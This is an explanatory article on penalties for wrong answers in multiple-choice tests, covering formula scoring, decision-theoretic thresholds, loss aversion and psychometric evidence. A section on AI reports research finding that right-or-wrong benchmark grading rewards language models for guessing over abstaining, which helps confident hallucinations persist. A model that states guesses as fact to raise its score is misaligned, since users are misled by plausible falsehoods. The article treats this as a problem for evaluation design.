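# Penalties for Wrong Answers in Human Tests and Their Lessons for Grading AI

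## How a penalty for wrong answers works

A penalty for wrong answers is a scoring rule that deducts marks for each wrong answer and gives zero for each question left blank. Examiners have used such rules since at least the First World War, mostly on multiple-choice tests, and have long argued about whether to penalize wrong answers, how large the penalty should be, and which test-takers it disadvantages. In 2025 and 2026, AI researchers adopted such penalties to discourage language models from guessing.

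The usual alternative is number-right scoring, which gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. (For AI systems, researchers call this accuracy.) It is simple, but because a wrong answer scores the same as a blank, a test-taker should never leave a blank. Picking at random on a five-option question earns 0.2 points on average and risks nothing. A person who knows nothing about any of 40 four-option questions can expect to get 10 right by guessing, while an equally ignorant person who leaves them all blank gets zero. Even if everyone guesses, some will score higher than others by luck.

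Negative marking is any rule that subtracts marks for a wrong answer and gives zero for a blank. The classic version is formula scoring, which subtracts 1/(C−1) points for a wrong answer on a question with C options. That is a quarter of a point with five options, a third with four, and a full point on a true-false question. Leaving a question blank is called omission in the testing literature. When a language model declines to answer, for example by saying "I don't know", researchers call it abstention.

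### Where the formula comes from

*NCME Instructional Module on Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)* (Frary, 1988) describes the original reasoning for the penalty, which assumes that a test-taker either knows the answer to a question or guesses blindly among all the options. Frary calls this assumption simplistic.

Suppose someone guesses blindly on G questions. On average G/C of those guesses come out right and G(C−1)/C come out wrong. An examiner cannot see the lucky guesses, because on the answer sheet they look exactly like knowledge. The wrong answers are visible, though, and under this picture every one of them is a failed guess. There should be one lucky guess for every C−1 failed ones, so W wrong answers point to about W/(C−1) lucky ones. Subtracting these from the number right, R, gives the formula score:

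FS = R − W/(C−1)

In Frary's example, someone takes a test of 50 questions with five options each, gets 25 right and 12 wrong, and leaves 13 blank. If the 12 wrong answers were blind guesses, they should be four-fifths of all the guesses, so there were about 15 guesses, of which 3 were right. Subtracting those 3 from the 25 right answers leaves 22, the same score the formula gives: 25 − 12/4 = 22. The 13 blanks neither add to the score nor reduce it.

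Real test-takers do not fit well with the formula's assumption that people either know an answer or guess blindly. *Survey of Studies on Correction for Guessing and Guessing Instructions* (Freeman, 1952) lists several problems with this assumption, including people's ability to rule out some options, their habits of favouring answers in certain positions, and differences in their willingness to gamble. The most important is partial knowledge, which means knowing enough to eliminate some options but not enough to identify the right one. The formula does not account for a person who narrows five options to two and then picks one.

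These objections make the formula a shaky estimate of how much a person knows, but it still makes a blind guess worth exactly zero points on average. On a question with C options, a blind guess gains 1 point with probability 1/C and loses 1/(C−1) points with probability (C−1)/C. The expected gain and the expected loss are both 1/C, so they cancel.

If everyone answers all N questions on a test, every answer that is not right is wrong, and the formula score becomes (C × R − N)/(C−1). On the 50-question test, 30 right answers give a score of 25, and 40 give 37.5. People with more right answers still get higher scores, so everyone keeps the same rank. A penalty can therefore change the ranking only if some people omit questions. Frary adds that in practice some people almost always do under formula scoring.

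### When answering beats leaving a blank

Let L be the penalty for a wrong answer and p the test-taker's probability of being right. Answering gains 1 point with probability p and loses L points with probability 1 − p, so it is worth p − (1 − p)L on average. A blank is worth zero. Answering is the better choice whenever

p > L/(1 + L)

This quantity is the answering threshold. Someone who wants the highest expected score should answer when their chance of being right is above the threshold and omit the question when their chance is below it. An examiner who wants a threshold of t needs to set a penalty of t/(1 − t).

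| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering threshold | Formula scoring uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | (number-right scoring) |
| 1/4 | 20% | five options |
| 1/3 | 25% | four options |
| 1/2 | 33% | three options |
| 1 | 50% | two options |
| 3 | 75% | never |
| 9 | 90% | never |

Putting the formula-scoring penalty of 1/(C−1) into the expression gives a threshold of 1/C, the success rate of a blind guess. With five options, that is 20%. Anyone with even slight useful knowledge about the question is above the threshold and should answer. Formula scoring is therefore mild, with a threshold that never exceeds 50%. An examiner who wanted people to answer five-option questions only when they were at least 75% sure would need a penalty twelve times as large.

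The formula doesn't justify a meaningful penalty on questions without answer options. As the number of possible answers (C) grows, blind guesses succeed less often and there is less gain to cancel, so the penalty of 1/(C−1) shrinks towards zero. A penalty on questions that people or models answer in their own words needs another justification, such as the harm a wrong answer might do.

All of this is useful only to people who can judge their own chances of being right. Calibration is the agreement between how confident people are and how often they are right. If a well-calibrated person is 70% sure of each of a hundred answers, about 70 will be correct. An overconfident person loses marks by answering too often, while an underconfident person omits questions that were worth answering.

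### Rewarding blanks instead

An examiner can create the same incentive without taking any marks away. Start with the scores under a penalty L: 1 for a right answer, 0 for a blank, −L for a wrong one. Add L to each, which gives 1 + L, L and 0. Then divide by 1 + L. A right answer is again worth 1, a wrong answer is worth 0, and a blank is now worth L/(1 + L), the same number as the answering threshold. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, use this rescaling to replace error penalties with credit for abstaining, on the ground that the incentive is easier to grasp. If a blank earns 75% of a point, a test-taker should answer when more than 75% likely to be right. The matching penalty is 3 points. (The 2025 preprint of the paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), puts it at 2, which is a slip; a penalty of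 2 gives a threshold of 67%.)

In Frary's example, each of the 13 blanks would earn 0.2 points and wrong answers would lose none, for a total of 27.6 instead of 22. Everyone else's score would rise too, and the ranking would stay the same as long as everyone is given the same questions. Testers knew about this variant well before the AI work. Frary mentions a 1986 textbook by Ebel and Frisbie that includes it.

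The two versions are equivalent for a test-taker who cares only about the expected score. But people may also be risk averse, preferring a sure score to a gamble with the same or a somewhat higher average, or loss averse, weighing a lost mark more heavily than a gained one. In experiments, they do not always treat the two versions alike.

### Why "guessing penalty" is a misleading name

Under formula scoring, blind guessing neither gains nor loses points on average, and guessing with partial knowledge gains points. Take a five-option question with a quarter-point deduction. Someone who can rule out one option and guesses among the other four gains about 0.06 points on average. Ruling out two options raises the gain to 0.17 points, and ruling out three raises it to 0.38. Someone who doesn't guess in these cases, perhaps because people often call the deduction a "guessing penalty", misses out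 on those points.

The rule penalizes wrong answers, whatever their cause. A test-taker who firmly believes a false answer is not guessing, but still loses the quarter point. Frary points out the odd result that, among people who hold the same false belief, a timid one who leaves the question blank scores higher than one who answers it.

The older name, "correction for guessing", is no better, and Frary calls it a severe misnomer. It suggests that the formula recovers the score a person would have got if guessing were impossible, say on a fill-in-the-blank version of the test. The formula can't do this, because points from informed guesses stay in the total and people can recognize answers they could not have produced. It also doesn't remove points gained by luck. Someone who guesses blindly on 40 four-option questions expects 10 right and 30 wrong, for a formula score of zero, but a lucky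 guesser who gets 13 right scores 13 − 27/3 = 4.

### Origins, and what examiners told test-takers

According to Frary, multiple-choice tests drew two complaints when they came into wide use. Educators thought points gained by guessing were undeserved, and the scores looked too high compared with those from short-answer tests. Lowering the score for each wrong answer addressed both complaints.

An early large-scale case is the Army Alpha, the group intelligence test that the United States Army gave to literate, English-speaking recruits during the First World War. *A Study of American Intelligence* (Brigham, 1923) reproduces the test papers and describes the scoring. The book's purpose was to rank races and nationalities by their results, but it is a useful record of how the tests worked. On every test whose questions had two possible answers, the score was the number right minus the number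 wrong, which is formula scoring with C = 2. In one of these tests, the men had to mark 40 pairs of words as the same or opposite in meaning. A man who underlined "same" every time would get 20 right and 20 wrong, and score zero.

The printed directions on that test told the men to guess if they could not be sure, and did not mention the subtraction. Because totals below zero counted as zero, a recruit who guessed at everything could gain a few points by luck but could not score below one who wrote nothing. Blind guessing was therefore still slightly worthwhile. In the sample Brigham describes, 393 of the 1,047 men scored zero or one, which he attributes to illiteracy, failure to understand the instructions, and random answering.

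By the mid-1920s, subtracting wrong answers was a textbook method with known weaknesses. The handbook *Procedures in employment psychology* explains that random answers to two-choice questions should cancel out, but that most people who guess will not score exactly zero. It mainly recommends longer tests, on which luck matters less. It also reports early trials with conflicting results. Ruch and Stoddard found that subtracting wrong answers lowered reliability, which is how consistently a test would rank the same people if they took it again, and so did Paterson and Langlie. Wood found that in four out of five examinations with more than 50 questions, it raised validity, which is how well scores reflect or predict what the test is supposed to measure.

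Some psychologists doubted that the penalty should come from a theory of guessing. L. L. Thurstone worked out how to choose the weight on wrong answers that makes scores correlate as closely as possible with an outside criterion, such as success in a job. That weight is usually negative, but its size need not be 1/(C−1). In the 1950s E. F. Lindquist also wanted to replace the correction formulas with something more empirical. His paper was not published until 2015, as Lindquist and Hoover's *Some Notes on Corrections for Guessing and Related Problems*. Freeman noted that finding the best weights for each test could take too much work to be practical. Diamond and Evans observe in *The Correction for Guessing* (1973) that before computers, examiners who weighted answers at all typically used the simple three-way rule of the correction formula.

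The instructions changed more than the formula did. For a number of years, Frary writes, examiners using the formula commonly told people not to guess if they were unsure. In 1967 the psychometrician Frederick B. Davis objected that people who followed this advice lost marks. Suppose two test-takers with the same knowledge are stuck on 15 four-option questions and can rule out one option on each. One follows the instructions and leaves all 15 blank, for zero points. The other guesses among the remaining three options and can expect 5 right and 10 wrong, for 5 − 10/3, or about 1.7 points.

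Davis proposed telling people how the scoring worked and encouraging them to answer even when unsure, especially if they could eliminate an option or had "a hunch or feeling about which choice is correct". They were to avoid only wild guessing among all the options. By 1988, according to Frary, almost all instructions for formula-scored tests took this approach.

Under the formula, a blind guess scores the same on average as a blank, so test-takers gain nothing on average by following the remaining advice against blind guessing. The examiner benefits, because fewer blind guesses mean less luck in the scores. Formula scoring therefore depends on test-takers following the advice anyway, without also skipping questions on which they could make an informed guess. Surveys that Frary cites found that some test-takers believed random guessing would lower their scores.

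### Why AI researchers took up the subject

Developers compare language models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, and most benchmarks use number-right scoring. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks in mid-2025 and found that nine graded answers simply as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". On the tenth, WildBench, where another language model marks each reply out of ten, an admission of ignorance could still score lower than an answer with factual errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that under right-or-wrong grading, a model, like a student who faces no penalty, never does best by abstaining, whatever it believes about the answer. They argue that this helps hallucinations (plausible falsehoods stated with confidence) persist, since developers choose and tune models by these scores. In their results for two older OpenAI models on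 SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and declined to answer the rest. Number-right scoring ranks o4-mini higher, but a penalty of even a tenth of a point per wrong answer would have put GPT-5-mini ahead.

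## What decision theory says about the size of the penalty

Answering a question under negative marking is a small gamble. The test-taker knows how many points a right answer gains and a wrong one loses, but has to estimate the chance of being right. Decision theory, the study of how people do and should choose under uncertainty, helps predict who will take the gamble. Several researchers have combined it with statistical models of test scores to work out how large the penalty should be, and their answers range from no penalty to a fairly large one.

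Take a five-option question with a penalty of 1/4. A test-taker has correctly ruled out two options and can't choose between the other three, so their chance of being right, p, is 1/3. The average gain from answering is

1/3 × 1 − 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6

A blank is worth zero, so someone who wants the highest expected score should answer.

### Loss aversion and risk aversion

Now suppose this person minds losing a mark twice as much as they enjoy gaining one. The possible gain still counts for 1/3. The possible loss, which was 1/6 on average, now also counts for 1/3, and the person is indifferent between answering and leaving a blank. More generally, if someone multiplies losses by a factor λ (lambda), answering a question with penalty L appeals to them when p − λ(1 − p)L is above zero, which means

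p > λL/(1 + λL)

With λ = 1 this is the ordinary answering threshold. Higher values push it up:

| Penalty | Threshold with λ = 1 | With λ = 1.5 | With λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 20% | 27% | 33% |
| 1/3 | 25% | 33% | 40% |
| 1 | 50% | 60% | 67% |
| 3 | 75% | 82% | 86% |

An examiner who knew each person's λ could compensate by dividing that person's penalty by it. For the person who counts losses double, a penalty of 1/8 brings the threshold back to 20%. But λ differs from person to person, and everyone faces the same penalty.

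With a quarter-point penalty, a person with λ = 1 and a person with λ = 2 both leave a question blank when p is below 20%, and both answer when it is above 33%. Between those values, only the person with λ = 1 answers, and the loss-averse person gives up as much as an expected 1/6 of a point per question. The difference in score between two equally knowledgeable people therefore depends on how many questions fall in that range.

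Risk aversion about the total score has a much weaker effect, because a single question changes the total so little. Someone who has 40 marks and values a total by its square root values each extra mark slightly less than the one before. Their threshold on the next question is 20.1%, compared with 20% for someone who maximizes expected marks.

It's different when one or two marks matter a lot. Suppose the pass mark is 25. A student who is certain they have exactly 25 should leave the last question blank even if they are 70% sure of the answer, because a right answer gains them nothing and a wrong one makes them fail. A student who is certain they have 24.5 should answer even if they have no idea. Both choices are right, even though they don't maximize the student's expected score.

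Loss aversion also breaks the equivalence between penalizing wrong answers and rewarding blanks. *On the strategic equivalence of multiple-choice test scoring rules* shows that the two versions lead to the same choices only if test-takers are risk-neutral, although examiners can adjust the marks so that the versions match for risk-averse people too. In the worked example, the rescaled version gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.2 for a blank. No mark is negative, so a person who counts losses from zero faces no losses that would count double, and will answer at p = 1/3 because the expected mark of 1/3 is more than 0.2. If they instead think of the 0.2 as already theirs, a wrong answer counts as a loss, and they are again indifferent between answering and leaving a blank.

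### Misjudged chances

So far we have assumed that the test-taker knows their own p. Suppose instead that they have ruled out the two options as before but underestimate their chance of being right, putting it at only 0.15. That is below the 20% threshold, so they leave the question blank and forgo the expected 1/6 of a point. Their blank looks the same as one left by a loss-averse person or by someone who knows nothing.

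Overrating has the opposite effect. Suppose a test-taker believes that p is 1/3 when it is really 1/10. This could happen if the options they ruled out include the right answer 70% of the time, which leaves a 30% chance to divide among the other three. They answer, and on average they lose:

1/10 × 1 − 9/10 × 1/4 = −0.125

They would have done better by guessing at random among all five options, for an average score of zero. Under number-right scoring, the same misinformed answer would have gained them 0.1 points on average.

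Misjudging the chance of being right lowers a test-taker's expected score only if the estimated and actual chances fall on opposite sides of the threshold for answering. Someone who is 90% sure but has only a 60% chance of being right should still answer if the penalty is a quarter point. With a penalty of 3 points, the threshold is 75%, and the same overconfidence loses them 0.6 points per question on average. Ordinary overconfidence therefore does less harm under mild penalties than under severe ones, which require good calibration.

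Karlsson and Lunander (2025), in *Cutoff Point in Multiple Choice Examinations using Negative Marking*, compare the statistical power of negative marking and number-right scoring. Power here is the chance that a test detects that a person knows enough to clear a cutoff. When a test-taker is about equally confident on every question, the two methods have roughly the same power. When confidence varies a lot between questions, negative marking has more power, presumably because a blank then separates the questions a person knows from the ones they don't. This advantage shrinks as people misjudge their knowledge, more so when they overrate it than when they underrate it, and with enough misjudgment number-right scoring has more power.

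### The argument for having no penalty

Budescu and Bar-Hillel (1993), in *To Guess or Not to Guess*, show that under formula scoring a rational person who wants the highest expected score never does better by leaving a question blank. With five options, the probabilities add up to 1, so the most likely option has a probability of at least 1/5, which is the threshold where answering and leaving a blank have the same expected score.

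By this reasoning, the person who put their chances at 0.15 was inconsistent as well as wrong. If their favourite option had a probability of 0.15, the probabilities of all five could add up to at most 0.75 instead of 1. People may well still think this way, for instance because they suspect a trick or because they judge each option separately and never check the sum.

This is an awkward result for a rule meant to discourage guessing. If test-takers leave blanks, it has to be for some reason other than maximizing their marks, such as loss aversion, doubt, obedience to the instructions, or running out of time. An examiner who uses the formula relies on traits that the test isn't supposed to measure.

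Budescu and Bar-Hillel also argue that it is very hard to write good instructions for people who are not fully rational or who have goals other than the highest expected score. They write that even the advice to answer whenever one has partial knowledge is problematic, though it generally helps. It can fail the misinformed test-taker above, for example, because false partial knowledge feels the same as real partial knowledge.

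They therefore endorse number-right scoring. Under it, everyone does best to answer every question, whatever their attitude to risk and however poorly they judge their own chances, so these differences stop affecting scores. The drawback is that scores depend more on lucky guesses. In *Scoring and keying multiple choice tests* (2005), Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Attali argue against formula scoring more bluntly. They call it a "dominated" practice that trained professionals have adopted, meaning that some alternative is always at least as good.

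Calling the penalty dominated is too strong unless the lucky guesses that number-right scoring rewards are harmless. A proof about rational choice can't establish that, because it depends on how much those guesses affect scores.

### Luck against bias

A penalty has two opposite effects on the accuracy of scores. It reduces the role of luck, because some people stop guessing. It also adds bias, because cautious people score lower than bolder people who know just as much.

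Espinosa Alejos and Gardeazabal (2007; journal version 2010) weigh these effects in *Optimal Correction for Guessing in Multiple-Choice Tests* and favour a relatively high penalty. They combine item response theory, a family of statistical models in which the chance of a right answer depends on a person's ability and the question's difficulty, with the assumption that students decide optimally whether to answer. According to Akyol, Key and Krishna's *Hit or Miss?* (2016), the simulations assume particular distributions of ability, difficulty and risk aversion, and are used to find the penalty that makes scores correlate most closely with knowledge.

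The high penalty discriminates against risk-averse students, but Espinosa Alejos and Gardeazabal find this effect small compared with the measurement error that the penalty prevents. This result holds whether or not students can have partial knowledge, under different ways of normalizing the score, when risk aversion is related to knowledge, and when the exam has a pass mark. In their simulations, the average difficulty of the questions should also be close to the students' average level of knowledge, and difficulty should vary widely from question to question.

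Bias could be the smaller problem, even though a loss-averse person can lose a lot. To see how, consider an invented test with 50 five-option questions. Two students both know 20 of the answers, can narrow another 15 down to three options, and have no idea about the last 15. We put all the scores on one scale by using the equivalent marks of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.2 for a blank, but we assume the students see the quarter-point deduction.

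- Under number-right scoring both students answer everything. They expect 20 + 5 + 3 = 28 marks, and luck moves their scores up or down by about 2.4 marks (one standard deviation).
- With the penalty, a student who answers the 15 half-known questions and skips the 15 unknown ones also expects 28 marks. Luck now accounts for only about 1.8.
- A student who weighs losses a little more than double skips all 30 and gets exactly 26 marks every time.

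The penalty creates a gap of 2 marks between students who know the same things. If half of a class behaves each way, luck and caution together produce a spread of about 1.6 marks in their scores, less than the 2.4 marks that luck alone causes under number-right scoring. The penalized score, though biased, is therefore better at telling these students apart from students who know more or less.

If the penalty rises to a full point, the threshold is at least 50% for everyone, so both students skip all 30 uncertain questions and get identical scores. In this example the higher penalty removes the luck and the bias, which may help explain why Espinosa Alejos and Gardeazabal favour a higher penalty.

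The high penalty has two drawbacks, however. The test no longer measures what the students partly know, so they score the same as someone who knows the same 20 answers and nothing else. Bold and cautious people also still behave differently, but now on questions where they have a 50% to 67% chance of being right. If a test has many such questions, the high penalty creates the bias it seemed to remove. The best penalty therefore depends on the distribution of p, which a simulation has to assume.

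A better measurement is also not necessarily fairer. Luck helps a student on some tests and hurts them on others, but the loss-averse student loses 2 marks on every test.

### Short tests and long tests

In the same example, the gap between the bold and the cautious student grows in proportion to the number of questions, while the spread due to luck grows only with the square root of that number. On a 200-question test with the same mix, the gap would be 8 marks, and the total spread in the mixed class would be about 4.8 marks under either scoring rule. On longer tests, number-right scoring would have the smaller spread.

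Test length is central to Direr's (2025) *Efficient Scoring of Multiple-Choice tests*. In its model, test-takers are loss averse, and the examiner chooses the marks for a wrong answer and a blank together, rather than always giving zero for a blank as some models do. The examiner chooses them to minimize the mean squared difference between scores and abilities, which counts both luck and bias and gives large errors extra weight.

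Weak test-takers' answers are mostly noise, but if they leave blanks instead, the examiner can't tell those with partial knowledge from those with none. Whether answers or blanks cause more error depends on the number of questions.

A simplified example, not Direr's own, shows the mechanism. In a group of weak test-takers, each person's chance of being right is the same on every question, and these chances are spread evenly between 20% and 40% across the group. The examiner wants to estimate each person's chance. If everyone answers all the questions on a 20-question test, the share of right answers typically misses the true figure by about 10 percentage points. If everyone leaves everything blank and the examiner credits each blank with 0.3, the group's average, the typical error is only about 6 points. On a 200-question test, the error from blanks is still about 6 points, but the error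 from answering falls to about 3. Answering starts to give the more accurate estimate at around 60 questions.

Direr's results follow the same pattern. On tests of limited length, it is efficient to encourage the weakest test-takers to skip questions, so the best mark for a blank is positive. An earlier version of Direr's paper (2020) adds that shorter tests should give a stronger incentive to skip. On very long tests, the best mark for a blank is negative, so that even weak test-takers answer.

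A loss-averse person might need that push. In the worked example with λ = 2, a blind guess feels like a loss of 0.2 points, since the gain counts for 0.2 and the possible deduction for 0.4. If the test deducts 0.1 points for a blank, leaving the question blank also feels like a loss of 0.2, so the person becomes willing to guess.

In Direr's model, loss aversion helps the examiner on short tests. In the earlier example of weak test-takers, if a blank earns 0.3, those with more than a 30% chance of being right would rather answer. To get everyone to omit, the examiner has to raise the credit to 0.4, which overstates the average person's knowledge by 10 percentage points and removes most of the benefit. But if people see a wrong answer as losing the 0.3 they could have had, and weigh that loss 1.6 times as heavily as a gain, they will all accept 0.3. Their caution lets the examiner get the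 blanks without offering extra credit. Budescu and Bar-Hillel take nearly the opposite view, treating caution as something that contaminates the scores.

According to the Paris School of Economics' summary of Direr's work, *How to score a multiple choice test?*, number-right scoring was efficient in simulations only on tests with more than about 80 questions. Formula scoring estimates ability with similar error, because it reduces the effect of luck but hides some partial knowledge. Both rules set the mark for a blank badly, and an examiner using either would need about 30% more questions on average to match the most efficient rule.

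Those figures come from a simulation and would change with its assumptions. Based on them, though, the long-disputed choice between the two standard rules may matter less than the mark for a blank answer, which both rules set at zero.

### A model in which every penalty does harm

Budescu and Bo (2015), in *Analyzing Test-Taking Behavior*, also start from item response theory, but they combine it with prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 account of risky choice. In prospect theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point rather than as totals, and they weigh losses more heavily than gains, so loss aversion can affect every question, even when the stakes are small.

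Budescu and Bo conclude that when test-takers fully understand the scoring rule, any penalty harms both test-takers and test-makers. Test-takers always lose more than they should, and those who are risk averse and loss averse lose the most. For test-makers, a more severe penalty increases the bias of the estimated scores and the variance and skewness (lopsidedness) of their distribution.

*Empirical Option Weights for Multiple-Choice Items* notes that researchers using similar quantitative models have sometimes reached opposite conclusions about the best penalty, and cites the conflict with Espinosa Alejos and Gardeazabal as its example.

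### Why the conclusions differ

Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of a good score. Espinosa Alejos and Gardeazabal look for the highest correlation between scores and knowledge. If a penalty lowers every score by 3 marks, the correlation doesn't change. It falls only when people with the same knowledge lose different amounts. Budescu and Bo count bias as a harm even when everyone loses the same amount. An equal loss doesn't change which applicants are in the top 5%, but it matters to an examiner who wants to know whether a student has mastered 60% of the material.

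Variance also has different implications under the two criteria. If everyone answers every question, raising the penalty from 0 to 1 doubles the gap between the scores for a right and a wrong answer. This quadruples the variance of each person's score but leaves the ranking unchanged. A larger variance makes the ranking worse only if it grows faster than the variance that comes from differences in knowledge. Budescu and Bo's finding on variance and the finding that a high penalty improves correlation could therefore both be right.

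The 2-mark gap also depends on how cautious people are. With λ = 2, the student in the 50-question example is on the verge of skipping all the half-known questions. With λ = 1.4, the threshold is 26%, so the student answers all of them and the gap disappears. Akyol and colleagues' estimates from the Turkish university entrance exam imply thresholds of roughly 25% to 26% for typical test-takers, which would favour the penalty's defenders, at least for students who have practised for years under that rule.

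The effect of a penalty depends most on whether people leave questions blank. If everyone answers every question, a penalty doesn't change the ranking, so it neither makes the test more accurate nor biases it against cautious people. In *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification*, Pink, Meisel and colleagues (2026) simulated exams with five-option questions on which everyone answers everything. They compared penalties of 0, 1/4 and 1, and set each pass mark at the score expected from someone who knows half of the material and guesses the rest, which was 60%, 50% and 20% of the maximum, respectively. All three rules passed and failed exactly the same people.

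Longer tests classified students more accurately. When knowledge was spread evenly across the simulated students, the exams classified 90% of them correctly after 24 questions and 95% after 94. The size of the penalty mattered only when Pink and colleagues kept the pass mark at 60% for all three rules. Its only effect then was to make the exam harder, and students needed to know 50%, 60% or 75% of the material to pass, depending on the rule.

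False beliefs complicate matters further. Calaf Chica and García Tárrago (2021) simulated test-takers with three traits: real knowledge, cautiousness (how likely they were to guess when they didn't know) and erroneous knowledge (falsehoods they had learned as facts). Erroneous knowledge substantially changed how reliable the scoring methods were, including negative marking. Someone who firmly believes a falsehood will answer rather than leave a blank, so the penalty lowers their score without preventing the error. Whether that is a flaw depends on the purpose of the test. An examiner who wants to estimate how much someone knows may prefer not to deduct marks for false beliefs, but one who is licensing doctors may want to.

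Justifying a particular penalty therefore requires knowing how often test takers are unsure, how reliable their sense of being unsure is, and how much caution varies among people with the same knowledge. These are mostly assumptions in the models, and small changes in them can reverse the recommendation. The case for a penalty looks reasonable for tests of moderate length where people judge their chances fairly well and differ little in caution. It weakens as tests get longer, and it is weakest where confidence is a poor guide to knowledge.

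## Does formula scoring make test scores more accurate

Psychometricians, who study how well tests measure things, have compared formula scoring with number-right scoring on real tests, and have argued about the results since at least the 1920s. They mostly judge accuracy by reliability (consistency) and validity (measuring the right thing). Formula scoring often raises reliability a little, especially on true-false tests with many questions that people can't answer. The evidence that it raises validity is much weaker.

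### The cost of lucky guesses

Zimmerman and Williams (1965) point out in *Effect of Chance Success Due To Guessing on Error of Measurement* that guessing makes scores less accurate because some people gain more points from it than others. If everyone gained the same number, guessing would only add a constant to each score. Someone who guesses blindly on 20 five-option questions gets 4 right on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.8, so two equally ignorant people can easily end up 3 points apart.

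A penalty can't undo this luck after the fact, but it may persuade people to leave those questions blank. Frederic Lord, a psychometrician at the American test developer Educational Testing Service, tried to calculate how much that would help. His *Formula Scoring and Validity* (1962, also published as a journal article in 1963) derives how much random guessing reduces validity in a fairly restricted case. The loss is generally small when measured as a change in a correlation, but not necessarily when measured as the equivalent change in test length.

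Both can be true because correlations rise slowly as tests get longer. Suppose a test has a reliability of 0.66 and correlates 0.50 with later grades. If less guessing raises its reliability to 0.72, and all of the improvement comes from measuring knowledge better, the correlation with grades rises only to about 0.52. To get the same improvement by adding questions, though, the examiner would need about a third more of them. (This follows from the Spearman–Brown formula, the standard way to predict how reliability changes with test length.)

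Lord's *The Effect of Random Guessing on Test Validity* (1964) used real data to estimate how much validity would have fallen if people had been forced to guess at random on the questions they left blank.

### Lord's assumption

These calculations depend on an assumption about what people do when they are unsure. The traditional assumption is that people either know the answer or guess at random, which Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, calls "usually totally implausible". He proposes a different assumption, under which he finds formula scoring "clearly superior", and asks for studies to test that assumption.

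*Multiple-choice math tests* (Andrà and Magnano, 2011) quotes the assumption as Lord published it in 1975. Lord assumed that if the same person answered a test under formula-scoring directions and under number-right directions, the two answer sheets would differ only in that any responses omitted on the first would be "replaced by random guesses" on the second.

This allows for partial knowledge and false beliefs, and even for some blind guessing under formula scoring. But it rules out leaving a question blank if the person would have got it right more often, or less often, than by chance.

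To see why formula scoring wins under this assumption, take a test of N questions with C options each. Under formula-scoring directions, a person gets R right and W wrong and leaves O blank. Under number-right directions, the same person gets the same R right and also guesses on the O blanks, which adds O/C points on average. So

number-right score = R + O/C + luck

where the luck averages zero and has a variance of O(C − 1)/C². Because W = N − R − O, the formula score can be rewritten as

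FS = R − W/(C − 1) = C/(C − 1) × (R + O/C) − N/(C − 1)

Apart from a change of scale, the formula score is R + O/C, where R is the number of right answers, O is the number of blanks, and C is the number of options per question. This is the number-right score a test taker would get on average by guessing randomly on the blanks. Actual guesses add luck, which has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points for 15 blanks on a five-option test. Formula scores therefore contain less noise than number-right scores if even one person leaves a blank.

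*A test of Frederic Lord's premise relative to formula scoring* (1988), a Virginia Tech thesis, describes this as a potential psychometric justification for formula scoring that came only in 1975, though examiners had used the rule since the early 1900s. The advantage should be largest for people who omit the most answers, usually those who know the least. Lord's *Relative Efficiency of Number-Right and Formula Scores* (1974) gives a way to estimate how the two scores compare at each level of ability.

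### When the two scores rank people identically

If nobody omits a question, the formula score is a linear transformation of the number-right score, so the scale changes but everyone keeps the same rank. The test's reliability and its scores' correlation with any outside measure also stay the same. Formula scoring can therefore make scores more accurate only by changing how people answer.

Frary extends the result to people who do omit questions, provided that they have average luck. Suppose someone answers everything under number-right scoring and, under formula scoring, guesses at least as often as the directions advise. The same linear transformation then connects their expected scores, written E(FS) and E(NR):

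E(FS) = C/(C − 1) × E(NR) − N/(C − 1)

The student in the earlier example faces 50 five-option questions, knows 20 answers, can narrow 15 more questions to three options, and has no idea about the last 15. Under number-right scoring, this student expects 28 points, which the equation converts to a formula score of 22.5. Under formula scoring, a student who follows the directions and skips the last 15 expects 25 right and 10 wrong, for a score of 25 − 10/4 = 22.5. Guessing on those 15 despite the directions gives an expected 28 right and 22 wrong, for the same score of 28 − 22/4 = 22.5.

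Frary concludes that formula scoring can't provide fundamentally different information about a person's ability. Andrà and Magnano argue that if Lord's assumption is true, formula scoring is pointless because it only rescales expected scores.

But an expected score is an average over many sittings, and each person takes the test once. In the example, skipping the last 15 questions reduces the spread due to luck from about 2.4 points to 1.8, and Lord's argument depends entirely on that reduction.

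The equation also holds only if people answer every question under number-right scoring, and many don't. Andrà and Magnano cite figures from the Graduate Record Examinations (GRE), an American test for applicants to graduate school. In 1984, shortly after the GRE dropped its penalty, only 44% of test-takers answered every question, and 5%, or about 3,000 people, omitted at least 20. Cautious people lose fewer points under number-right scoring only if they know that they should guess.

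### What blanks measure besides knowledge

The main objection to Lord's argument is that people leave questions blank even when they could have answered them with better than random odds, so the scores partly measure how willing people are to guess.

According to Frary's summary, early tests of Lord's assumption gave conflicting results. In 1977 Rowley and Traub reported data suggesting that people who believe they know nothing about a question still do better than chance on it. The same year, Cross and Frary found that people did better than chance on questions they had omitted, and that the gains were related to personality. Angoff and Schrader, who used large samples and equivalent groups, concluded in 1984 that there was no reason to expect better-than-chance results. Two years later, Albanese reanalysed their study and estimated above-chance success in one phase of it.

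Much more data comes from Dutch medical schools, where students take a "progress test" several times a year. The test covers the whole curriculum, so junior students can't answer most of it. The schools used formula scoring with a "question mark" option until they switched to an adaptive test, which picks questions to suit each student and has no such option. *The Effect of the Question Mark Option in Progress Testing* (van Wijk, Donkers and colleagues, 2025) followed 5,914 students across the switch. Among students with the same score on the old test, those who had left more blanks generally did better on the new one. In the first-year group, each additional standard deviation of blanks went with a score 0.47 standard deviations higher, and this figure fell steadily to 0.22 in the fifth-year group.

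This fits the view that the penalty understated what cautious students knew, particularly early in their training. But the study didn't measure caution directly, and the two tests differed in other ways. Van Wijk and colleagues also found mostly negative relationships within subgroups of fifth-year students, though these are hard to interpret because the subgroups were based on the scores being compared.

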